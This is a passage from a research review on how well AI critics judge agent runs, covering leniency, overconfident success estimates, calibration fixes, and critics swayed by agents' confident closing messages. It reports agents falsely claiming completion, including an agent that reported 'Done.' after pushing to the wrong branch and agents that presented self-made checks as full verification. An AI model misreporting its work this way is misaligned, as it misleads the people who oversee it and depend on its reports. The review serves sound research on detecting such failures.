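Votes are more reliable if the system may decline to answer. The Youtu-Agent Team combined three critics, two with the strict prompt and one with the lenient prompt, and kept only unanimous verdicts. In *CUARewardBench*, 89.8% of the acceptances and 93.3% of the rejections were correct. But the critics disagreed on roughly a third of the runs, which received no verdict. A simple majority of the same three critics judged every run and was 83.1% accurate, compared with 82.0% for the best single critic. Abstaining may suit a developer who can collect more runs to replace the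 discarded ones, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to know whether it can stop.

### Grades, steps and subgoals

A reward is more informative if it also reflects how well the agent worked. Sun and colleagues therefore had people grade the successful runs for alignment and efficiency in a part of the benchmark called OSReward-Multi. Alignment is high if the agent did nothing beyond what the user wanted. An agent that accidentally clicks on an advertisement and then returns to the task gets a middling grade. Efficiency is high if the agent took a direct path.

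Critics were much worse at grading successful runs on alignment and efficiency than at pass-or-fail verdicts. Their scores are macro-recall, the share of runs graded correctly at each level, averaged over the levels, so a critic that gives every run the same grade scores 50%. On alignment, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 58.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 52.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.6%. A critic can score below 50% because it gets no credit for the grade when it wrongly calls a successful run a failure. On efficiency, the same three scored between 68% and 71%.

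The low alignment scores also reflect leniency, because critics gave nearly every run the top grade. They could rank the runs slightly better than their grades implied, so some of the problem is that their cutoff for a top grade is too low. But their ranking was also poor. Even GPT-5.5, again the best critic, put a better run ahead of a worse one only about two-thirds of the time.

Single steps are also harder to judge than whole runs. For *CUARewardBench*, annotators chose 346 steps that mattered to the outcome, favouring good steps that were not obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. GLM-4.5V was again the most accurate critic, but it judged only 67.9% of the steps correctly, compared with 82.0% of whole runs. It approved 89.0% of the good steps and 55.5% of the bad ones. Because the annotators favoured deceptive steps, it would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

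The most detailed test so far gives a more favourable result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which an agent must complete before starting the next. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours marking which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family served as critics and had to produce the same labels for an entire run in one response.

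At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest critic, correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% for a second human working independently. These overall agreement rates do not show whether most of the errors were failed subgoals judged as complete.

GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind the second human on the other judgments, scoring 61.9 against 91.6 on feasibility and 74.7 against 94.1 on progress. These are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and give the rarer answer as much weight as the common one. Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective. For example, a step that adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug could count as progress or not. But two people working separately still agreed on these questions far more often than the critic agreed with people, so subjectivity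 can explain only part of the gap.

More reasoning made the critic better at judging completion but more optimistic about feasibility. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether subgoals were complete 83.8% of the time, ten points less than at the highest effort. This gain is far larger than those Sun and colleagues measured, perhaps because the critic had to track long runs with many subgoals instead of giving one verdict, and because several of the earlier comparisons were between models that were already reasoning. Annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the critic marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at the highest effort.

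### How far stronger models have closed the gap

Newer and larger models are better critics. In the human-labelled test by Sun and colleagues, balanced accuracy rose from 82.9% for GPT-4o to 87.4% for GPT-5 and 89.8% for GPT-5.5. Most of the gain between GPT-4o and GPT-5 came from catching more failures, as the share of failed runs correctly rejected (the true negative rate, or TNR) rose from 69.0% to 87.9%. TNR then stayed level, and GPT-5.5 improved mainly by rejecting fewer successful runs. Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a critic that supplies rewards in training, and the best models roughly meet it on ordinary runs.

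Later models may well have improved further. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-human results on subgoals and GPT-6 Astra's low rate of wrong acceptances on the robot actions in AgentRoboCritic both suggest this. But both tests cover short stretches of work, and the earlier critics failed most on long runs whose final record looked convincing.

Weaker critics also stay in use because they cost less. Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. That requires 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5 at May 2026 prices. A developer who chooses a cheap general-purpose model instead gets a critic like those lower in the table, which accept far more failed runs.

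## Stated chances of success that are too high

A critic can give the probability that a run succeeded instead of a verdict. In principle this is more useful, because a developer can set the minimum probability for accepting a run and send doubtful runs to a person. But it only works if the critic gives failed runs clearly lower probabilities than successful ones. In most tests on coding agents, the difference is small and nearly all the probabilities are too high.

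### Three coding models and their own patches

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of hard software problems, to agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Solutions to problems in the collection change 107 lines in four files on average. A separate session of the same model acted as a critic and estimated the chance of success before, during and after each run. Before the run, the critic had only the task description and the existing code. During the run, it also had the agent's steps so far. After the run, it had the finished patch, applied to the code. The table gives the average estimates in percent. It also includes estimates from a second critic that had to search the finished patch for bugs first.

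| Model | Runs that succeeded | Before the run | After the run | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

Every average is at least 20 points too high. Estimates this far off can be worse than none. A critic that answered 50% for every run would have a Brier score of 0.25, the square of its 0.5 error on each run. The estimates made after the run had worse (higher) scores of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude.

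The errors were mostly overestimates, consistent with the leniency critics show in their verdicts. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs put it below 30%. The low success rates cannot explain this difference, because each percentage covers only failed runs or only successful ones.

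The critics also ranked the runs little better than chance. The next table gives the AUROC, with the published 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Before the run | After the run | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

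Only one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.50, so most of these results are compatible with guessing.

All three models ranked the runs slightly better before the attempt than after it, even though they had less information then. None of the differences is statistically significant, and three differences would all be in the same direction by chance one time in four.

### What a plausible patch does to the estimate

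Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a finished patch shifts the critic's attention from how hard the task is to how reasonable the code looks. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser built on parts of Google's Chromium. Before the run, the critic estimated a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk, according to its output, was that the agent needed the exact name Chromium uses for the setting and had nowhere to look it up.

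After the run, the critic estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. The critic had listed what the patch added, including a new value and a check for the right software version, and judged the logic sound. Sensible-looking code doesn't show whether a name defined in another project is correct, so the critic had no good reason to lower its estimate of that risk.

This case isn't typical. Access to the patch raised the average estimate only for GPT, from 70% to 73%, while Claude's fell slightly and Gemini's fell by 22 points. If finished patches mislead critics, they seem to do so by making some bad runs look good, not by raising every estimate.

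### Doubt that carries little information

The critics also estimated the chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps. Their average estimates fell as the runs went on, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". GPT's went from 67% to 63% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 80% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 37% to 17%.

Claude's confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout, and the drop was larger for successful runs (46 points) than for failed ones (38). A developer who stopped runs when the estimate dropped below some level would therefore have stopped successful runs about as often as failing ones.

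Calibration figures alone don't show how well a model can tell successes from failures. Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the second because its average stated chance of success fell from 58% to 37%, closer to the true rate of 27%. Over the same period, its AUROC, which measures how well it separates successes from failures, fell from 0.62 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

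Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 while its last estimates were still 45 points too high on average. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, warn about such cases, where the standard measures look acceptable but the probabilities are too distorted to use in deciding when a person should take over.

Claude's average stated chance of success rose from 17% three quarters of the way through a run to 61% once the patch was finished. This may be because an unfinished run looks like a failing one and a finished patch looks like a success.

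### A search for bugs

For the second kind of review, Kaddour and colleagues told the critic to find problems, such as edge cases and ways the patch could fail. It had to explore the code and report any flaws it found before estimating the patch's chance of success. This took about 23 steps instead of 13 and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

One failed patch was supposed to make a book identifier available in search results on Open Library, an online catalogue. The ordinary critic found that the patch added the identifier in the same way as similar ones and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting critic found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output and estimated 25%.

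In this case the bug search found a real fault, but the prompt might also lower every estimate, even when there is no fault. To check, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the estimate fell, on average, from the ordinary review to the bug search in successful runs and in failed runs.

| Model | Drop on successful runs | Drop on failed runs | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
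| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

GPT's estimates fell by the same amount on successful and failed runs, so the search lowered them without helping GPT tell the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failed runs, which suggests that the search gave these critics some information about whether a run had succeeded. However, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

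Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after each run raised AUROC to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the best result for each model. It also raised overconfidence to 44 points for GPT and 46 for Claude, its highest level for either model.

### What recalibration can repair

If a critic's numbers are merely too high, a developer can correct them with a formula. The usual choice is *Platt scaling*, which replaces an estimate z with

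p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b)),

where the developer chooses a and b to fit runs with known outcomes. For GPT's ordinary reviews, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search only reduced it to 0.30.

But the formula cannot improve the ranking. As long as a is positive, the runs stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the original estimates contain no information about success, the best fit is a = 0, and the formula gives every run the same estimate, the agent's average success rate.

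The Brier score shows how much of an improvement comes from the correction alone. If a share s of the runs succeeded and the corrected estimates p are perfectly calibrated, then

Brier score = s(1 − s) − Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of the estimates, a measure of how widely they are spread. For GPT, s is 0.35, so a constant answer of 35% would score 0.23. That is already a large improvement on the original 0.40, with no ability to judge individual runs. Only the second term reflects that ability, and it is small when the critic cannot separate good runs from bad ones.

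*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found overconfidence in four small coding models. It measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to each token as they wrote a program, not from a stated chance of success. Recalibration made these confidence estimates much more accurate on average, but they predicted success hardly better than the overall pass rate did.

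One method tested in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) used the probability that a second language model assigned to the agent's last action. On SWE-bench Verified, its ECE was only 0.10 because its estimates clustered around 69%, close to the 73% of runs that succeeded. But its AUROC was 0.47, so it was no better than guessing at telling successful runs from failed ones.

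Recalibration also requires reliable labels, which the self-reward critic was supposed to make unnecessary. *Confidence Comes from Experience* tested whether a model could supply these labels itself. Its method looks up similar past runs and uses their success rate to correct a new estimate. When the model's own judgments replaced the true outcomes, the method ranked runs worse than it did with no outcome labels. The model's labels were wrong on the runs that mattered, which were failures it had confidently rated as successes.

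### Forecasts and paid contracts

A second study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), tested whether experience makes models better at judging their chances of success. It covered Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One study began with 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could be a very serious mistake. All the models were still overconfident, although most did better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

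Next, the models received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for a correct solution or lose $1 for a wrong one. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in its context. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the problems it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

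Only some models learned from their losses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its decisions or its estimates of its chances of success, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate remained above 50%.

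The models that improved mainly became more selective, while their ability to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones barely changed. They must have had some of this ability from the start but not used it because their early estimates of success were too high. Without it, they would have been declining contracts at random, which would also earn nothing on average.

### Sensible decisions from wrong numbers

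Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions matched their stated chances of success. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and looked in each group for a stated chance above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, so the losses came mostly from the estimates. If a model puts its chance at 80% when it is really 50%, accepting looks like a good bet.

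The cut-offs also show how much the models disliked losing money. Let u(w) be the value a model places on having w dollars. At the cut-off probability p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no winnings accepts a contract only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70%. If its utility u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, then u(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this sense, so a small drop in their estimates could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

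Barkan and colleagues count it as further evidence of rationality that u always rises with wealth. But the equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

p · [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) · [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

so if one extra dollar has positive value, the next one must too, whatever the cut-offs are. The evidence for sensible decisions is therefore the consistent use of a cut-off. Even this consistency may partly come from the answer format, in which the model had to write its estimate immediately before its decision.

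### Estimates after every step

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its solution. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that it was being tested on the accuracy of these estimates, not on solving the problem.

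All ten model configurations were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this part of the study, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' ability to rank successful runs above failing ones improved early in the task, then fell below where it started. At first, their confidence rose quickly on the runs that would succeed, which set those runs apart. Later it slowly rose on the failing runs too, and the gap narrowed.

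Most of the OpenAI models improved at ranking as they worked. Four of the ten configurations, all from OpenAI, ranked significantly better in their estimates after submission than in their first estimates. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better than the others.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found overconfidence in every model they tested, and neither found that more information reliably corrects it. In both, the critic was the same model as the agent, though Kaddour and colleagues also found overconfidence when models judged patches written by another company's model.

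They disagree about what happens to confidence during a run. Claude Sonnet's rose in one study and Claude Opus 4.5's fell sharply in the other. There are several possible reasons:

- Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself, in the middle of its work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate session that read the steps so far.
- The separate session had instructions to look for signs of confusion and to consider whether the approach was sound. The agent's prompt had no such list.
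- SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, so there may have been more visible trouble in the middle of a run.
- When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps. Their later averages therefore include finished runs.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of their disagreement is still unknown. But the disagreement shows that a rise or fall in confidence can mean different things in different systems.

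The studies also differ on whether critics judge better before or after the work. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts were slightly better, while Barkan and colleagues found that some models judged significantly better after submission. The second study had five times as many tasks, so its result is more reliable for the models it covers. Hiding the finished work therefore may not make a critic better at ranking runs.

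### Newer models

Models released later in 2026 were also overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had models forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks, then compared the forecasts with the results of up to 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2, a large open model, was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

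A model's forecast can depend very little on its ability. On one task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

King and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a critic of finished runs by three other models. They used only the harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, along with office workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym and long tasks from SkillsBench, which gives the agent written guidance. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen-3.8 27B.

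| Tasks | Runs that succeeded | GPT-5.6 Sol: ECE / AUROC | Qwen-3.8 27B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.66 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39% | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.60 |
| SkillsBench | 49% | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.65 |

On the office workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than a critic that always answered 100%, which would have had an ECE of 0.61. The same model came close to human accuracy when it judged subgoals in OSWorld-Pro. That test used the model's highest reasoning effort and asked about each subgoal separately, while King and colleagues used medium effort and asked for one number for the whole run.

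The paper also tests splitting the question into smaller claims, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the results. Multiplying automatically lowers the final estimate, since five claims at 95% give 77%. For Qwen, the method greatly improved calibration on all three sets, but the AUROC on the software problems fell from 0.66 to 0.57. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the AUROC rose on all three sets, including from 0.50 to 0.67 on the office workflows, so the smaller questions did provide new information for that model.

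*Confidence Comes from Experience* reports much better results for four models that rated their own finished work on the full SWE-bench Verified. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.79 with an ECE of only 0.11. By contrast, *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for a coding agent's stated confidence on the same benchmark.

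Part of this variation may come from the mix of tasks, since the full benchmark includes easy, quick fixes that King and colleagues left out, and these may have raised the AUROC. The mix cannot explain all of it, because when *Confidence Comes from Experience* compared only attempts at equally difficult tasks, stated confidence still had an AUROC of about 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks, six of which did not involve agents. So some untuned models can rank their own work usefully, at least on some tasks, even when their stated chances are too high. Training can produce a useful signal where it is missing, as Hathidara showed with a small agent whose step-by-step estimates were close to guessing before training.

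## What the critic reads: the agent's account or the state of the world

A critic judges a run from its record, much of which the agent wrote. The agent's reasoning, commands and closing message describe what it meant to do and what it believes it did. Screenshots, command output and database replies are better evidence of what happened, but they cover only part of it. The best-tested explanation for critics' leniency is that they rely heavily on the agent's account, and so tend to accept a failed run that ends with a confident message.

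In some test runs, the record lacks the decisive evidence, so no reader could tell whether the run succeeded. In others, the evidence is there, but the critic ignores or misreads it. A stronger critic may help in the second case, but missing evidence has to come from the environment.

### Failed runs that read like finished ones

A *false success* is a failed run in which the agent claims to have completed the task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one in which an agent had to update a pull request, a set of changes that a contributor proposes for a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated. The merge and the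 tests were real, so a reader who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

Agents also report checks that they designed themselves. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares combinations of models and agent software, examined 45 failed runs. Of these, 35 ended with a final report, and every report stated that the agent had verified all the requirements. The agent could not see the acceptance criteria, so it had relied on checks it made up. In 32 of the 35 runs, those checks apparently gave no warning. In the other three, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test, and the benchmark's tests then failed on exactly the items it had dismissed.

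False claims of success remain common among the newest agents. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control robots by writing code, an agent based on OpenAI's Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, and two based on Claude Opus did so in 27% and 34%. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 robot tasks and found that agents frequently declared success even when the failure was observable.

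### Taking away text and screenshots

The critics in Sun and colleagues' study normally saw the agent's full text and the last five screenshots. To find out what critics rely on, the researchers removed or changed one part of this record at a time and had 12 of the critics judge the same runs again.

| Change to the record | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
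| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| None, but rerun with sampling randomness | almost none | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots changed no more of the critic's verdicts than rerunning it on an identical record, while removing the text changed about three times as many. The comparison with reruns is rough because the other tests used no sampling randomness. Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend.

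Every changed verdict went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Since removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, about 15% of verdicts became wrong and about 8% became right. Some of these changes are noise, but they suggest how often the text had helped and how often it had misled. Overall, the critics were clearly more accurate with it. On websites, removing the text lowered accuracy by several times the average, because the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed earlier.

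Sun and colleagues attribute leniency to this reliance on text, since a critic that accepts the agent's account will also accept a false claim of completion. Their experiment shows that the text strongly affects the verdict, but it does not show that the text causes leniency, because the published results give the change in overall accuracy, not in the share of failed runs accepted. They also removed all the text but never all the screenshots, and the final screenshot may hold most of the useful visual evidence. Removing only the reasoning, where an agent mostly expresses its confidence, changed half as many verdicts as removing all the text.

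The Gemini 2.5 Flash critic in VisualWebArena accepted about half of the failed runs, even though it never received the agent's written reasoning. Persuasive reasoning by the agent therefore cannot be the only cause of leniency.

Individual cases fit this explanation. In one run from Sun and colleagues, the task required the agent to run "git status", a command that lists changed files. Neither the command nor its output appeared in the terminal, but the critic gave more weight to the agent's account of its work. In another, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, although the formula returned zero and the visible source data were not zero. In both cases, the critic ignored evidence in the screenshots that something was wrong. Critics also had more trouble catching failures that depended on reading the screen than planning failures, which are visible in the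 agent's text.

Long runs are harder for critics to classify. When eight of the critics judged OSWorld runs, the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37% once a run exceeded 16 steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this to missing evidence, because the last five screenshots cannot confirm everything a long task required. But on their own benchmark, showing critics up to 16 screenshots brought no steady improvement, so more images alone may not solve the problem.

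### Confident closing messages

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether critics can recognise false successes. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change bookings, orders or accounts. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The study used 9,876 published runs by agents from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 1,730 of them had failed.

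To find the false successes, Advani searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for phrases that agents use to claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been processed" or "all set", and phrases they use to admit failure or hand the problem over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run counted as a false success if the message had only phrases of the first kind, an honest failure if it had only phrases of the second kind, and ambiguous if it had both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. A human check of 200 runs from the first two groups agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

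Advani then had five critics judge about 95 false successes and 105 real successes. Each critic used five prompts:

- the whole record;
- the record without the closing message;
- the whole record with a checklist, for example whether the tools had reported errors;
- only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, without anything the agent wrote to the customer;
- the whole record with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

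Three critics also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
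| Tools only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No combination exceeded 0.65. With about 100 runs of each kind, a critic that guesses would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. Only four of the 28 results fall outside that range, all for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Advani tested only critics from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

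Advani attributes this to critics taking confident language as evidence of completion. Three of the critics, rating the likelihood of failure from 0 to 1, scored honest failures 0.27 to 0.36 higher than false successes. All these runs had failed, so a perfect critic would have rated both groups the same. The gap shows that critics notice when an agent admits failure and miss many failures that it doesn't admit. But the wording may not have caused the gap, because the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

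A smaller test measured the effect of the closing message alone. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honestly reported failures as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls and the rest of the record unchanged. As critics, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reversed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs, so a false closing message was enough to change the verdict in about a quarter of cases.

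Removing the agent's closing message raised the five critics' average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56. When the critics received none of the agent's messages to the customer, the average was 0.54, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Confident language makes some failures harder to catch, but these critics also struggled to tell from the tool calls and results whether the agent had done the job.

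### A word count that outperformed the critics

Advani also trained a much simpler program to separate false successes from real ones. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run's text and gives less weight to those that occur in many runs, a method called TF-IDF. A standard learning algorithm then uses runs with known outcomes to find which words go with failure. In its simplest form, the program computes

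score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is the weighted count of one word or phrase, and the algorithm chooses b and the w's to fit the known outcomes. On tasks that did not appear in its training data, this version reached an AUROC of 0.85. A version that used decision trees instead of a simple sum reached 0.83. A small neural network that reads words in context did no better.

The program can outperform a critic because it has learned from outcomes. The decision-tree version learned from labelled runs how often claims of success accompany failure, and phrases such as "has been", "successfully" and "refund of" were among its strongest features. An untuned critic has no access to those outcomes, so it must either accept a claim like "your refund has been processed", which suggests success to an ordinary reader, or check it against the rest of the record.

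Part of the program's score may come from how Advani labelled the runs. A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained a completion phrase and no admission of failure. Successful runs did not have to pass this filter, so the program could do well partly by learning to recognise it. To address this, Advani removed the 30 most important terms, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message also gave a high score, 0.92. But these scores match those from an easier test, in which the same tasks occur in both the training and test data, so the program could also have learned which tasks usually fail.

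A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem with phrases. Its agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and some of them write "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Tests then check the actual result. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". A program that counted the agent's calls to the apps separated these runs from those where the agent had written "fail" with an AUROC of 0.95.

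All the runs had failed, however, so the program recognised whether an agent would admit failure, not whether it had succeeded. The critics' best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is also not evidence that they judged badly, because a perfect critic would have called every run a failure and scored about 0.5.

Another of the study's headline figures is misleading. Advani reports that if people review the 10% of runs each method ranks as most suspicious, they find 72% of false successes using the word count and only 13% using the best critic. The published rates are consistent only if the two methods were scored on collections with very different shares of false successes, about 7% for the word count and nearly half for the critic. In the critic's collection, even a perfect method could find only about 21% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the runs. The AUROC comparison avoids this problem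 because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

The word count shows that the text contains information about success that the critics failed to use, but this information is about habits of speech in a particular setting. When Advani trained the program on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. A program that had learned to check claims against the database replies should have transferred better. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simple version recovered to 0.83.

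The results with the task specification are stronger evidence that critics ignore information they are given. The specification listed the actions the agent was supposed to take, so the critic could compare them with the actions in the record. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632, GPT-4o 0.529 and Llama 0.528, and missing information about the task cannot explain scores this low.

### When the result is not in the record

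*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which the record does not fully capture an agent's effects on files, running programs or a graphical interface. A failed run can then look complete in the record.

A short calculation shows why a better reader cannot solve this. Suppose some successful runs and some failed runs leave exactly the same record, and the critic accepts that record with probability a. On these runs its TPR is a and its TNR is 1 − a, so its balanced accuracy is

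(a + 1 − a) / 2 = ½.

This is no better than guessing, no matter how capable the model is. The value of a is higher for a lenient critic than for a strict one, but neither can tell the runs apart.

Park and Choi created a similar situation in their July 2026 experiment, where the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles although 56% of them brought none. The agent edited a small website to increase sign-ups, and after each change an evaluator decided whether to keep or undo it. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear call to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. Neither the agent nor a critic reading its work could see the simulator.

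Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first accepted the agent's verdict. The second was a stronger model that read the full files, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts. Park and Choi told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned it that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The third accepted a change only if the simulator measured more sign-ups. The site started with an average of 33 sign-ups.

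| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model reading the work | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured result | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

The acceptance rates in the top and bottom rows follow from the design, because an evaluator that trusts every claim accepts every change, while one that measures sign-ups rejects any change that doesn't raise them. In the more informative middle row, the stronger model filtered out some harmful changes, but 44% of the changes it accepted still reduced sign-ups. In one cycle it approved a new page header with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23. The model could work out the page's size and word count from the files, but it could not know how much each mattered to the simulated users.

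The critic rejected 60% of the unhelpful changes and accepted 63% of the improvements, so it had similar rates of lenient and strict errors. Missing evidence made it inaccurate but did not determine whether it erred toward leniency or strictness. The instruction to reject by default probably made it stricter than an ordinary critic.

As a control, Park and Choi gave the agent and the evaluators a task whose success was visible in the files. The site had to include a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same stronger model now made no mistakes. The agent's own verdict was still useless as a filter, since half of the changes it accepted brought no progress. In an earlier version of the experiment, software had cut off part of the critic's input, and 17% of the changes the critic accepted on this task brought no progress. With the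 full input and a view of each change, the figure fell to zero.

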